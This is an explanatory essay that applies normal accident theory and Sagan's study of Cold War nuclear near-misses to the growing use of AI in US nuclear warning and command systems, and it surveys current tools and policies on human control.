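# Artificial intelligence in nuclear warning and command: interactive complexity, tight coupling and the risk of system accidents

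## Perrow's two variables and the nuclear warning and command chain

States with nuclear weapons watch for attacks and maintain the means to order a response. In the United States, the sensors, networks, facilities, procedures and people that do this work are together called nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. NC3 has used computers since the Cold War, and governments and military researchers are now debating how much of its work artificial intelligence should do.

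Normal accident theory is one way to think about what could go wrong. The American sociologist Charles Perrow developed it after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in 1979. He published a first version in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and then a book, *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow argued that some technologies will eventually have serious accidents because of the way their parts connect, even with good equipment and careful staff. The political scientist Scott Sagan later tested the theory and its main rival against the record of US nuclear operations. Research on the safety of military technology still draws on the debate between the two theories, according to *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents.

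### Component failures and system accidents

Perrow sorted accidents by how failures combine. In a component failure accident, a part breaks and the consequences follow a path that engineers could foresee. When a dam gives way, for example, the result may be terrible, but people can understand how it happened. In a system accident, which Perrow also called a normal accident, several failures interact in a way that the designers did not anticipate and that trained operators cannot understand while it is happening. The failures may be trivial, and each may have a backup. In the updated edition of *Normal Accidents*, Perrow (1999) used the line "It is normal for us to die, but we only do it once" to explain that "normal" refers to a property of the system and not to how often accidents happen.

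Only a small minority of accidents are system accidents. A *Book Review* of the 1984 edition, written for a course at Ohio University, gives Perrow's rough figures for American nuclear power. Operators reported about 3,000 safety-related events a year. About a tenth were accidents and the rest lesser incidents. Perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of the accidents, or 15 to 30 a year, were system accidents. As far as the reviewer knew, none had hurt anyone except plant workers.

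Three Mile Island was the exception that drew attention. Its second reactor, like others of its type, had two water circuits. The primary circuit carried heat away from the core in high-pressure water. The secondary circuit took up that heat in steam generators and drove the turbine. At about four in the morning on 28 March 1979, the pumps feeding the secondary circuit stopped, probably because a small water leak had produced a false control signal. The turbine and the reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a reactor core keeps giving off heat after shutdown, and water still has to carry that heat away.

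Emergency pumps started at once, but two valves closed since maintenance two days earlier blocked their flow. A repair tag hid one of the two warning lights. Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and a relief valve opened. It should have closed when the pressure fell, but it stuck open. A light in the control room then misled the staff, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. All this took thirteen seconds. Perrow counted four failures: the stopped pumps, the closed valves, the stuck relief valve and the misleading light. The count depends on how one separates the failures. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, listed six human, design and mechanical failures in *IE Bulletin 79-05A* (1979), issued eight days after the accident.

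Cooling water escaped through the open valve for 140 minutes, until about a third of it was gone. No instrument measured the depth of water over the core. The reactor vessel was always full in normal operation, as the NRC's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* explains, so nobody had seen a need for one. The operators judged the depth from the level in the pressurizer, a tank connected to the primary circuit, and that level was high. They had learned in training to fear a completely full pressurizer, which can no longer absorb shocks in the pipes, so they cut back the emergency water. The core overheated, and more than half of it melted. The small release of radioactivity had no detectable effect on anyone's health.

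Babcock and Wilcox, the company that built the reactor, maintained that one valve had failed and that the operators had then failed to follow correct procedure. A presidential commission also named the operators' actions as the major cause. Perrow replied that cutting back the water was an error only in hindsight. The operators could not have known it was wrong without knowing what kind of leak they had, and their instrument readings were misleading.

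Perrow himself reported a more serious problem for his account. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut back the water. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority had anticipated the interaction too, and his memorandum describing the dangerous sequence reached Babcock and Wilcox eleven months before the accident. Perrow answered that organisations receive far more warnings than they can act on, and that the important ones stand out only afterwards. He added that the revised instructions issued after the accident proved dangerous at another plant within months. His answer defends the operators well, but it gives less support to the claim that the accident was unforeseeable. Three Mile Island therefore meets one part of the definition of a system accident, that it was incomprehensible at the time, better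 than the other, that it could not have been foreseen.

### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Two properties make a system prone to such accidents. The first is interactive complexity, the degree to which parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and nobody can see at the time. Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on the theory, gave a list of signs. The main ones are these:

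- Proximity. Parts with no working relation sit close enough for trouble in one to reach the other. On the tanker *Dauntless Colocotronis*, oil from a small gash seeped into the pump room and from there into the engine room, where it vaporised and exploded.
- Common-mode connections. Several parts depend on one shared item, so that a single fault disables them together. Engineers also call the result a common-cause failure.
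- Feedback loops. The output of one process returns to alter an earlier one, sometimes in ways the operators do not know about.
- Indirect information. Operators infer the state of the system from something else, as the staff at Three Mile Island inferred the water level in the core from the level in a tank.
- Limited understanding. People know that a process works without fully knowing why.

Complexity in this sense is a matter of degree and has little to do with how advanced a technology is. A factory that makes fighter aircraft is sophisticated, but its interactions are mostly linear, Perrow's word for those that follow an expected sequence or are easy to see. Linear interactions predominate in all systems. The *Book Review* suggests that they make up perhaps 90 per cent of interactions in the vulnerable systems and 99 per cent in others.

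The second property is tight coupling. The steps of a tightly coupled process follow one another quickly, in a fixed order, and cannot be delayed. There is only one method of reaching the goal and little slack, meaning spare time, material or people that would let someone notice a fault and correct it. The reactor at Three Mile Island was an extreme case even among reactors, since its steam generators could boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with the 15 and 30 minutes Perrow gave for two competing designs.

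When something goes wrong in a tightly coupled system, people have less room to improvise than in a loosely coupled one. They depend mostly on safeguards planned in advance, though luck still plays a part. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the staff used two pumps that were not designed to cool a core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days.

Perrow combined the two properties in a chart. The horizontal axis runs from linear interactions on the left to complex ones on the right, and the vertical axis runs from loose coupling at the bottom to tight coupling at the top. The post office is near the bottom left corner because its work is predictable and a delay does little damage. Universities are at the bottom right. Much that happens in them is unplanned, but a colleague can stand in for an absent teacher and a dean can retract a bad decision. Dams are at the top left because a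 failure there spreads immediately but is easy to understand. Nuclear power plants are at the top right, where system accidents are most likely.

A system's position on this chart can change. Perrow thought that air traffic control had become less tightly coupled once technology allowed controllers to keep aircraft in separate, narrow lanes. The chart does not measure harm. Perrow considered a system's capacity for catastrophe separately, and his case for abandoning certain technologies depended on it.

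Systems in the top right corner are also hard to organise. Tight coupling calls for central control, because events move fast and only the people at the top can see the whole system. But only the operators close to the equipment can make sense of an odd combination of small faults, so complex interactions call for local discretion. Perrow doubted that one organisation could be both centralised and decentralised, and he found that designers and managers usually chose central control. He saw no clear solution other than rebuilding the system to be simpler and slower, which would make it less efficient.

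High-reliability theorists disagree. They study organisations that have run hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious failures, and they attribute this record to constant training, redundancy, learning from experience and a commitment to safety at every level. In their view, a strong common culture resolves the dilemma because staff who share goals and habits can safely make decisions on the spot.

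### From sensor to launch

NC3 must ensure that nuclear weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. Officials call the first requirement positive control and the second negative control, and the pair is known as the always/never rule. The two requirements conflict, because a lock that stops an unauthorised launch is also another part that could fail during an authorised one. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026), a study for the Federation of American Scientists, describes how the American system would try to meet both requirements during a large attack. The warning and command chain runs roughly as follows.

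1. Detection. Infrared satellites pick up the heat of missile launches and would probably give the first sign of an attack. Large radars in Alaska, Greenland, Britain and the continental United States then track the missiles in flight.

2. Processing. Computers combine the data from the sensors. Their algorithms have to separate real launches from decoys, atmospheric effects and false signals that an intruder might plant in the network.

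3. Assessment. Officers judge whether the warning is real. The United States has traditionally given this task to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) and kept it apart from the command that would fire the weapons, so as to reduce the risk of an automatic or accidental launch.

4. Conference. A series of secure calls brings in more and more senior people. The first calls deal with the warning data. If the signs of attack grow firmer, a missile attack conference connects the president with the secretary of defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and US Strategic Command, which controls the nuclear forces. Each call follows a script.

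5. Decision and order. Only the president can authorise a nuclear strike. He chooses from a set of prepared options and proves his identity with codes on a card that he keeps on or near his person. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the decision into an emergency action message, a short encrypted order, and transmits it by several routes at once. Very low frequency radio carries it to submarines under water.

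6. Execution. Crews check that the message is authentic, and at least two people must act before a weapon can be launched. Electronic locks on most of the weapons add a last barrier. Commanders can recall bombers after take-off, but nobody can recall a ballistic missile.

The main safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which means confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics. A flaw that causes a false detection by an infrared satellite should not cause one by a radar. The Department of Defense issued guidance to this effect after two false warnings, one in 1979 that began with a training tape and one in 1980 that began with a faulty computer chip. The safeguard works only to the extent that the two channels are independent.

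An intercontinental attack might leave 15 to 30 minutes between the first warning and the first explosion, and a missile from a nearby submarine only a few minutes. All six steps have to fit into that time if the president is to launch on warning, which means firing after sensors detect an attack but before it lands. Hays set out two alternatives: the president could wait for the first detonations, or could ride out the whole attack and respond afterwards. The United States deliberately does not disclose which it would choose. A president who waits for a detonation cannot be deceived by a false alarm alone, because no missiles would arrive.

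### Written rules and learned components

The chain has long depended on software. Borning (1987) observed that short warning times had already made computers indispensable for analysing sensor data and controlling communications. Engineers write the rules for this kind of software. A simple rule might report a launch whenever a heat source exceeds a set brightness for a set number of seconds and moves like a rising rocket. Such programs can still be wrong, and large ones can contain errors that no test uncovers, but an engineer who investigates a false alarm can, with patience, find the instruction that caused it and change it.

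A learned component is software whose behaviour comes from training on data. Developers would show it many recordings of events such as launches, fires and sunlight on clouds, and a training procedure would adjust thousands or billions of numbers inside it until its answers matched the known ones. Nobody writes down what counts as a launch. Developers would use such a component because it may pick up patterns too subtle for a written rule, but engineers cannot read its criteria off the code. They have to learn how it behaves largely by testing it, and they can test only a tiny share of the inputs it might receive.

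*Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects evidence on how AI systems can fail in conditions that testing did not cover. Image classifiers that perform well on ordinary test pictures can fail when someone alters a single pixel, partly because they rely on features that predict the right answer but that people cannot see. Software trained in deliberately noisy conditions can also keep severe failure modes that appear only when testers search for them. Much of this evidence comes from inputs designed to cause failure, so it shows that such weaknesses exist but is little help in estimating how often a sensor would encounter one by chance.

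The same paper describes an older case that more closely resembles a warning system. In the 1970s and 1980s engineers introduced adaptive controllers, which estimated their own settings from incoming signals. Some ran steadily for long periods and then suddenly began to oscillate, because the signals during the quiet periods had carried too little information and the estimates had drifted unnoticed. Missile warning also consists almost entirely of quiet periods. This comparison applies only to software that keeps learning in use, and developers can avoid the problem by fixing a component's settings before they install it.

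Williams and Yampolskiy concluded that giving AI components a larger role makes a system harder to understand and so leads to more normal accidents. *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* applies Perrow's framework to AI in general and argues that such an accident will eventually happen. Both conclusions follow from Perrow's premises, not from accident statistics. How far they apply to NC3 depends on where in the chain a learned component is placed and which other parts it can affect.

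### The chain on Perrow's chart

Even without learned components, the chain shows most of the signs of interactive complexity. It has hundreds of connected parts. According to Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Many conventional sensors and networks feed into them or could do so. Some parts serve two purposes, such as the satellites that would carry nuclear orders but mostly carry ordinary military traffic. Important sites cluster around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one event could damage several of them. Information is indirect because people in the chain see only heat signatures and radar returns, not the missile itself. The chain also has at least one feedback loop. If one side puts its forces on alert, the other side's sensors may detect the change, and its forces may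 respond in ways that look threatening in turn. Understanding is also limited. Shanahan, a retired lieutenant general, pointed out that no existing model or simulation captures how the whole enterprise would behave in a real crisis.

The argument for placing the chain further to the left is that its main path is a simple line, with each step following from the one before, but this is also true of most of what happens in a nuclear power plant.

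How tightly the chain is coupled depends on the situation. In a launch on warning, it shows every sign of tight coupling. The decision cannot be delayed while missiles are in flight, the steps come in a fixed order, one person decides, and the safeguards are designed in advance. The chain also has Perrow's dilemma in a pure form, since the president has the authority but an officer or technician at a console is most likely to recognise a strange reading. In other crises, as Shanahan noted, leaders might have days or weeks to deliberate.

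The chain therefore belongs, provisionally, on the right-hand side of the chart, close to the nuclear power plant when leaders mean to launch on warning and well below it when they are prepared to wait. The tightness of the coupling is partly a matter of policy for a nuclear state, whereas a plant operator cannot choose how fast the core heats up. Waiting is risky, however, because a real attack might destroy the forces, communications or leaders needed for a reply. Cold War planners built much of the present system because they feared such a loss.

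## What Sagan found in the record of US nuclear operations

Perrow based his theory mostly on civilian industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and shipping. US nuclear forces looked like a counterexample because they had gone through the Cold War without an accidental nuclear explosion. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Sagan used formerly classified archives to find out how close they had come to one.

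### A test that should have favoured the optimists

Sagan compared high-reliability theory with normal accident theory. The two give different answers to four questions about organisations that run hazardous technology.

| Question | High-reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| How much priority does safety get? | Leaders can make it the first goal and will pay for it. | It competes with other goals and sometimes loses. |
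| Does redundancy help? | Backups can make a reliable system out of unreliable parts. | Backups add interactions, can hide faults and tempt people to take more risks. |
| Can culture and training keep operations safe? | Staff who share habits and train constantly will act safely on their own. | Nobody can train for an event that nobody has imagined, and loyal staff may protect the organisation's reputation first. |
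| Do organisations learn from mistakes? | Trial and error, helped by exercises, makes accidents steadily rarer. | Blame, secrecy and unclear causes distort the lessons. |

The nuclear forces should be a favourable case for high-reliability theory. Everyone in them had reason to fear an accident, money was plentiful, and members lived under strict discipline and largely apart from civilian society. If the pessimistic predictions held even there, they would probably also hold in organisations with fewer of these advantages.

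Sagan also widened Perrow's theory. Interactive complexity and tight coupling help explain how faults combine and spread, but they are less useful for explaining why an organisation leaves the faults in place. Sagan looked for the explanation in politics inside the organisation. A military command has several goals at once, and readiness to fight is often the most pressing. Its units also have their own budgets, independence and reputation to protect. A commander can sincerely want safety and still resist a change that would harm any of these. In a review, Perrow wrote that Sagan had brought the theory "much closer to maturity".

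*The Air Defense Command in the Cuban Crisis*, an official history by McMullen, Volan and other Air Force historians written soon after the crisis of October 1962, describes how the command scattered its fighters to smaller airfields. Crews sometimes had to fly the fighters' nuclear weapons back to home bases for maintenance. Air Force safety rules let a pilot jettison a weapon in an emergency, but the joint headquarters above the command ordered crews to remove the cartridge that made this possible. A pilot in trouble would then have had to land with the weapon on board, at some risk of fire, or abandon the aircraft.

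One air division stopped the flights and asked for a ruling. When told that the Joint Chiefs of Staff had approved the order, the division complied. Afterwards it recommended strict compliance with the Air Force rules, while its regional headquarters wanted to leave the choice to the joint commander. The disagreement was still unresolved at the end of the year.

### Four incidents in October 1962

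On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was placing nuclear missiles in Cuba. American forces went to DEFCON 3, on a readiness scale that runs from 5 in peacetime to 1 for war. Strategic Air Command, which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, went to DEFCON 2 two days later.

The clearest false warning of an attack came from a radar station at Moorestown, New Jersey. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's list of Cold War mishaps, which follows Sagan where accounts differ, the station was running a test tape that simulated a missile launch from Cuba just before nine in the morning on 28 October when a satellite came over the horizon. The operators became confused and told NORAD by voice line that a missile would land 18 miles west of Tampa, Florida, at 9.02. NORAD alerted its whole system. Nothing exploded at 9.02, and the operators then reported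 the cause of the mistake.

Two safeguards should have exposed the error sooner. A separate facility normally told the radar station when satellites would pass, but it had been given other work during the crisis. Other radars should have covered the same area, but they were not operating. McMullen and colleagues corroborate this for a radar at Thomasville, Alabama, which technicians did not finish converting to detect missiles until 29 October.

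That same afternoon, operators at a newly opened station in Laredo, Texas, mistook a satellite for two missiles over Georgia. NORAD staff believed the report came from Moorestown, so they trusted it more than they should have.

The Moorestown warning resembles a system accident in Perrow's sense. Each cause was minor, nobody had planned for the combination, and the operators could not understand it at the time. The warning did no harm because the chain from warning to response was loosely coupled that morning. NORAD could wait for the predicted impact time and see that nothing had happened. A policy of launching on warning would have removed that check.

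An incident at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California involved no equipment failure. The base tested long-range missiles, and its crews began fitting them with nuclear warheads when the alert started. They left one Atlas missile as it was because it was already scheduled for a test flight. Arms Control Wonk's *Organizations, Accidents, and Nuclear Weapons* (2010) quotes Sagan's account of the launch. The missile flew out over the Pacific at four in the morning on 26 October, without further orders from Washington. Senior officials were closely watching the missiles in Cuba and did not know that an American one had just taken off.

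The danger depended on what the Soviet Union could see. Michael Krepon pointed out in the Arms Control Wonk article that Moscow had no warning satellites in 1962. *Nuclear Deterrence as a Complex System* (Toton and Scouras, 2019), a Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory study, still calls the launch a high-risk close call. Toton and Scouras think Soviet observers were probably near the base and could have noticed the work on the warheads, but they concede that nobody knows whether Moscow learned of the launch. The incident is therefore better evidence about the American side, where nobody stopped a scheduled test despite the nuclear alert.

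Around midnight on 25 October, a guard at an air defence centre in Duluth, Minnesota, saw a figure climbing the fence, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm. The figure was a bear, but the alarm automatically triggered others at bases in the area, including Volk Field in Wisconsin. According to the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation's account, which draws on Sagan, faulty wiring at Volk Field turned the sabotage alarm into the signal for nuclear-armed interceptors to take off. The pilots knew that nobody would hold a practice drill during DEFCON 3, so they believed that war had begun. The rule against drills was a sensible precaution, but it led the pilots to rule out a harmless reason for the alarm. Staff contacted Duluth and learned of the error, and someone drove from the command centre to the runway and signalled to the aircraft to stop.

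McMullen and colleagues also describe the guard, the shot and the probable bear, but in their version the klaxon sounded at Duluth itself. The fighter squadron there could not identify the signal, so it sent its alert aircraft out as a precaution, then recalled them before they took off. The squadron had aircraft at both bases, so the two accounts may describe different parts of one event.

The difference matters for the theory because faulty wiring is a component failure, whereas a signal that pilots cannot interpret is an example of the indirect information that Perrow listed among the signs of complexity. In both versions, an alarm meant to warn of saboteurs started nuclear-armed fighters moving. They carried anti-aircraft rockets, so the immediate danger was a nuclear explosion over North America rather than an attack on the Soviet Union.

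At Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the Air Force deliberately worked around a safeguard while installing its first Minuteman missiles. The design required launch commands from two separate control centres, but only one was ready. *Building Malmstrom's Minuteman Missile Fields in Central Montana, 1960-1963* (Hallsell, 2021) reports that the head of Strategic Air Command told the wing's commander, Colonel Burton Andrus, to find a way to launch the missiles anyway. His airmen wired the critical part of a second launch control unit into the finished centre, so that a double crew could turn four keys at once. The first missile went on alert on 27 October, although the contractors had not finished their tests. The University of Arkansas Press' *Appendix 3.4 Wing I and 564 SMS Chronology* (2016) describes its condition as closer to "emergency combat status than true alert".

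Accounts differ on how much protection remained. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation states that the launch equipment and codes were all kept together at the silo, so one person could physically have launched an armed missile, and that crews repeatedly took missiles off alert to correct defects. Hallsell, the wing's historian, describes precautions that this account omits. Engineers checked the system for the risk of accidental launch and approved it. Crews then locked the heavy steel lids over the silos and disconnected the charges that would blow them open, so that a missile launched by mistake would explode in its silo. Before an intentional launch, a maintenance crew would have had to reconnect the charges and drive away quickly.

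These steps made an accidental attack on the Soviet Union much less likely than it might seem from the story alone. Andrus was still uneasy, and later said that being 99 per cent sure was not good enough when a mistake could start a world war.

The Malmstrom case also complicates the optimists' view of culture. Andrus believed that there was no weapon system that "professional airmen could not outsmart". High-reliability theorists admire such skill and confidence, but at Malmstrom airmen used their skill, under orders, to get past a safety rule because their commanders wanted the missiles ready.

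### The bomber near Thule

Sagan's most elaborate example of redundancy going wrong was an accident in January 1968 near Thule, Greenland, the site of one of the large missile warning radars. A Soviet attack might well have begun with the radar, so American commanders wanted to know at once if they had lost it. The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation lists three links between the station and NORAD:

- direct radio
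- a bomb alarm, a sensor that would show a red light at command posts if it detected the flash of a nuclear explosion
- a B-52 bomber that flew nearby and could relay radio messages

In November 1961, all the ground links between Strategic Air Command and the warning sites went dead. A bomber near Thule proved useful by contacting the station and confirming that there had been no attack, but it also carried nuclear weapons.

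On 21 January 1968 a fire broke out on board the bomber. The pilot prepared to land at Thule, but the fire spread quickly and the crew had to bail out before they could report it to headquarters. The abandoned aircraft passed over the base and crashed on the ice seven miles offshore. Its fuel and the conventional explosives in its bombs blew up, but did not set off a nuclear explosion.

Engineers at the time could not rule out that such a blast would set off the nuclear part of a weapon. If it had, the bomb alarm would have shown red and both the station and the aircraft would have gone silent, so all three links would have falsely indicated a successful attack. Officials in Washington would have had trouble working out the real cause, because the map of bomber routes that the president had approved showed no flight near Thule. The route had apparently changed without anyone telling the White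 House.

Commanders had therefore given the links a possible common cause of failure by flying an armed bomber close to the station it was supposed to check on. It is harder to judge how close the accident came to producing a false warning, because the full pattern required a nuclear explosion. If the bomber had hit the station without one, the alarm should have shown yellow, its signal for a lost connection. But during a power failure in the north-eastern United States in 1965, two of these alarms had wrongly shown red because of circuit errors.

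### Sagan's verdict and the official one

The armed services thought they had performed well in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Toton and Scouras quote Sagan's book, which cites a Defense Department assessment that praised "an exemplary degree of professional competence and skill" and an Air Force study that called the service's response outstanding. NORAD's commander sent his forces similar congratulations, according to a 2014 article for the American Historical Association by Lance Blyth, the command's historian. NORAD's half-yearly history covered the crisis in six of its 88 pages.

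There were grounds for the praise. Blyth reports that NORAD dispersed 155 interceptors to 20 bases in less than six hours and then kept its fighters at five minutes' notice for over a month. McMullen and colleagues count 3,588 sorties by fighters defending the south-east. In the air division that included Duluth and Volk Field, they attribute only one aircraft accident directly to the emergency, and it caused minor damage. But these assessments measured how well the forces had prepared to fight, and covered unplanned events much less. The false warnings of 1962 remained virtually unknown for many years, according to *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks during 1979-80 Led to Alert Actions* (2012), the National Security Archive's account of later alarms, which Sagan also treated as normal accidents.

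Sagan's book ends with the judgement that the commands had done their work "with less success than we knew", but also "with more success than we should have reasonably expected" (quoted in Milan, *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*). Sagan thought political leaders had asked the impossible of the commands by holding them to the always/never rule, and he did not attribute the problems to incompetence.

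Sagan found the pessimistic theory a better guide to what went wrong, but a theory that predicts eventual disaster also has to explain such a long period without one. He attributed that record partly to the good sense of individuals and partly to luck.

### What near-misses can show

Nobody can compare the two theories by counting accidental nuclear wars, because there have been none. An optimist can see each incident as proof that the safeguards worked, where a pessimist sees a disaster averted by luck.

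The Nuclear Age Peace Foundation calculates that if each of 20 incidents had a one in 100 chance of leading to war, the chance of avoiding war in all of them was about 82 per cent. If the risk was one in ten, the chance of avoiding war in just seven incidents was below half. The arithmetic is correct, but the foundation assumed the risks. If the risk was one in 10,000, the chance of avoiding war in all 20 would be 99.8 per cent, and the historical record would look the same.

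Toton and Scouras point out that nobody has assessed how likely the incidents they take from Sagan were to lead to escalation. They also cite JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, which concluded that it is impossible to validate a model that predicts rare events if no such event has yet occurred.

A near-miss can still show that a path to disaster exists, and planners had overlooked several of the paths Sagan described. The incidents also differed in what stopped them. The quick call to Duluth, which checked an alarm with its source, supports high-reliability theory, as do the locked lids at Malmstrom. At Moorestown the planned cross-checks were missing, and the matter was settled only when the predicted impact time passed. At Vandenberg nobody on the American side intervened. This evidence is mixed, and it bears more on whether unplanned interactions occur than on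 how often they would end in war.

Toton and Scouras draw a stronger conclusion from the same record. They distinguish a complicated system, such as a Swiss watch, which behaves as its design implies, from a complex one, in which a small cause can have a disproportionate effect. They look for five marks of complexity: many components and interactions, significant interactions, disproportionate responses, parts of very different kinds, and parts that can act outside central control. They cite the Vandenberg launch as their example of action outside central control. Their example of a disproportionate response is a B-52 whose crew made a small navigation error over Alaska and flew about 1,300 miles, to within 300 miles of Soviet airspace, before a ground station corrected them. They place this incident in the missile crisis, but it happened two months earlier, on 23 August.

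They conclude that the nuclear deterrence system of 1962 had all five marks, that the present one keeps most of them despite many improvements, and that such a system might fail even when no single component has failed. The last claim goes further than Perrow, whose system accidents begin with interacting failures. It fits Vandenberg well, since the missile, the crew and the schedule all worked as intended. But the test is easy to pass, because they count any one of the five marks as enough and assume that the interactions were significant without showing it independently. They give a reason not to rule out failures of the whole system, but no estimate of how likely such failures are.

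## Where AI is entering warning and command systems

Most of the equipment in Sagan's incidents was simple, such as wiring, alarms and a test tape. The United States is now modernising NC3 as part of a wider renewal of its nuclear forces. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the Federation of American Scientists' summary of a roundtable of more than 60 specialists, puts the cost of running and updating those forces at nearly $1 trillion over the next decade. Participants said that AI was already in some components of NC3, but how much an outsider can learn from this depends on what counts as AI.

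### Rule-based programs and learned ones

Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications*, trace AI in nuclear operations back several decades. But they count expert systems as AI, and many of these apply rules that engineers have drawn from specialists' knowledge. Missile warning systems, for instance, use rule-based programs to recognise a launch and calculate the missile's path, which people then confirm. These programs are not trained on data. Mishra and Reiner add that security planners have traditionally preferred software whose reasoning is transparent, predictable and open to checking.

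They also describe newer tools in supporting roles, such as monitoring equipment, predicting breakdowns and training operators. The Federation of American Scientists writes only that AI "may potentially" help with predictive maintenance in NC3, so the two accounts disagree about whether this use has begun.

US Strategic Command's 2025 statement to Congress, which Mishra and Reiner quote, suggests that its adoption of AI is at an early stage. The command said it wanted AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", asked for more data scientists and saw opportunities to "bridge the gap toward adopting AI/ML [machine learning] into the nuclear systems architecture". It would have had little reason to mention a gap if it had already adopted the technology widely. Adoption also probably varies among the more than 100 systems that Shanahan counted in the Air Force, so an AI tool in one of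 them is weak evidence about the rest.

### What is known about each link

Most public examples involve processing sensor data. NORAD's Pathfinder tool combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors into one picture. Previously, the data stayed in separate systems. Mishra and Reiner report that it has let operators assess threats faster. Pathfinder is the best-documented case of AI close to the warning mission, although combining data is a more modest task than judging whether a missile attack has begun.

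In 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force. According to *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), the software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile, so that operators can discard false tracks.

In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which looks for commercial technology with military uses, asked companies for software to identify space and missile threats (Peck, 2026, *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats*). The Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine would combine live video, satellite images, radar data and classified intelligence reports, and display results within five seconds, preferably two, with a confidence score for each alert. The request allows for an analyst who takes part in each step, a person who only supervises,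 or an automated process, and it asks for direct links to other machines. The project is meant for space and missile threats in general, and the request does not show that its output would enter the nuclear chain.

There is less evidence of AI use further along the chain. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions progress in using AI to protect NC3 from cyberattack. The Federation of American Scientists lists uses that planners might consider, such as routing messages, drafting and auditing war plans, and advising the president during a conference.

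| Status | Use | Link in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| In use | Rule-based recognition of launches | Detection and processing |
| In use | Pathfinder at NORAD | Processing |
| Under way, extent unclear | AI for NC3 cybersecurity | Networks throughout the chain |
| In development in 2024 | Northrop Grumman's filter for false missile tracks | Processing |
| Sought from industry in September 2026 | Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine | Possibly processing and assessment |
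| Proposed | Comparing a suspected launch with past ones; spotting faulty sensors | Detection and processing |
| Proposed | Advising leaders; routing messages | Conference, decision and order |
| Ruled out by stated US policy | Letting AI decide to use nuclear weapons | Decision |

Secrecy limits what such a table can show. Outsiders generally cannot tell which version of a tool is running, how often it is wrong, or whether an officer assessing an attack sees its output. Some of the evidence is indirect, such as the military contractors' job advertisements cited in *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine*, a critical article in The New Republic. General Dynamics wanted an AI engineer to simplify command and control at Strategic Command, and Lockheed Martin wanted a researcher at the command's headquarters to work on AI for nuclear deterrence. The magazine treats the advertisements as proof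 that AI is entering nuclear command. They show that contractors have plans and money for the work, but they are weak evidence that any resulting system is in service.

### The conventional systems that feed the chain

AI has advanced much further in conventional military intelligence and planning than in nuclear warning and command. US forces used AI for intelligence and planning in the 2026 war against Iran. Scharre and Depp wrote in June 2026 that nuclear uses were "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning, operations and office work. The same month, *Agentic-AI tool aims to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (Tucker, 2026) described software that can carry out a series of tasks with some independence.

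The difference probably has several causes. Private companies build most advanced AI for commercial customers, and an intelligence office can adapt a general tool more easily than a missile warning centre can. Software for nuclear use may have to run on isolated networks and pass specialised tests that do not yet exist. Conventional operations also happen often, so users can check a tool's output against what happened, whereas nobody has ever had to detect a large nuclear attack.

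On 28 February 2026, a strike on an elementary school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Agahi presents the strike as a warning about relying on AI-generated assessments without adequately verifying the intelligence behind them.

Information crosses the boundary between the two kinds of system. An officer who receives a launch warning will interpret it in light of what intelligence analysts have said about the other side's intentions. If those analysts rely on AI, the AI can influence the officer's assessment without being part of NC3. Rhombus Power, for example, has a $200 million Air Force contract for an AI platform that supports strategic decisions. The New Republic reports that one of the company's products made about 32,000 predictions in 2023, of which 25,000 (78 per cent) were accurate. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing what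 the product predicted, because software that forecast "no missile launch" every day would almost always be right but would never warn of a launch.

Rhombus also gives an example of AI calming a crisis. Company officials say that during hostilities between India and Pakistan, their product identified activity at Pakistani bases that observers could have mistaken for nuclear escalation. If they are right, AI outside the nuclear chain helped to prevent a misreading, but the claim comes from the company that sells the product.

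Golden Dome, the planned American missile shield, may bring AI still closer to nuclear warning. The programme is expected to cost $185 billion, with its first working parts planned for 2028. The New Republic reports that one supplier is offering missile warning products for it, along with AI-enabled systems for tracking threats quickly. The shield is meant for defence, but tracking incoming missiles is also a central task of nuclear warning.

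The Federation of American Scientists proposes barriers against what it calls function creep, in which a support tool gradually takes on more sensitive work. An agency would need a new review, new tests and new authorisation before moving a tool closer to a nuclear decision.

### What governments have promised

American officials have consistently said that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. General Anthony Cotton, who led Strategic Command in 2025, told Congress that AI should never make that decision. His command went further in a statement, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for any action critical to informing a president's decision on nuclear use or to carrying it out. "Informing" appears to include warning and assessment. The statement does not explain what the person must do, so someone who approves a computer's conclusion in two seconds would arguably be in the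 loop.

Congress adopted narrower language in its defence act for the 2025 fiscal year, which AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638* reproduces. Under the section, US policy is that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the validation of orders and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". The section is a statement of policy and does not specifically ban AI in warning or planning.

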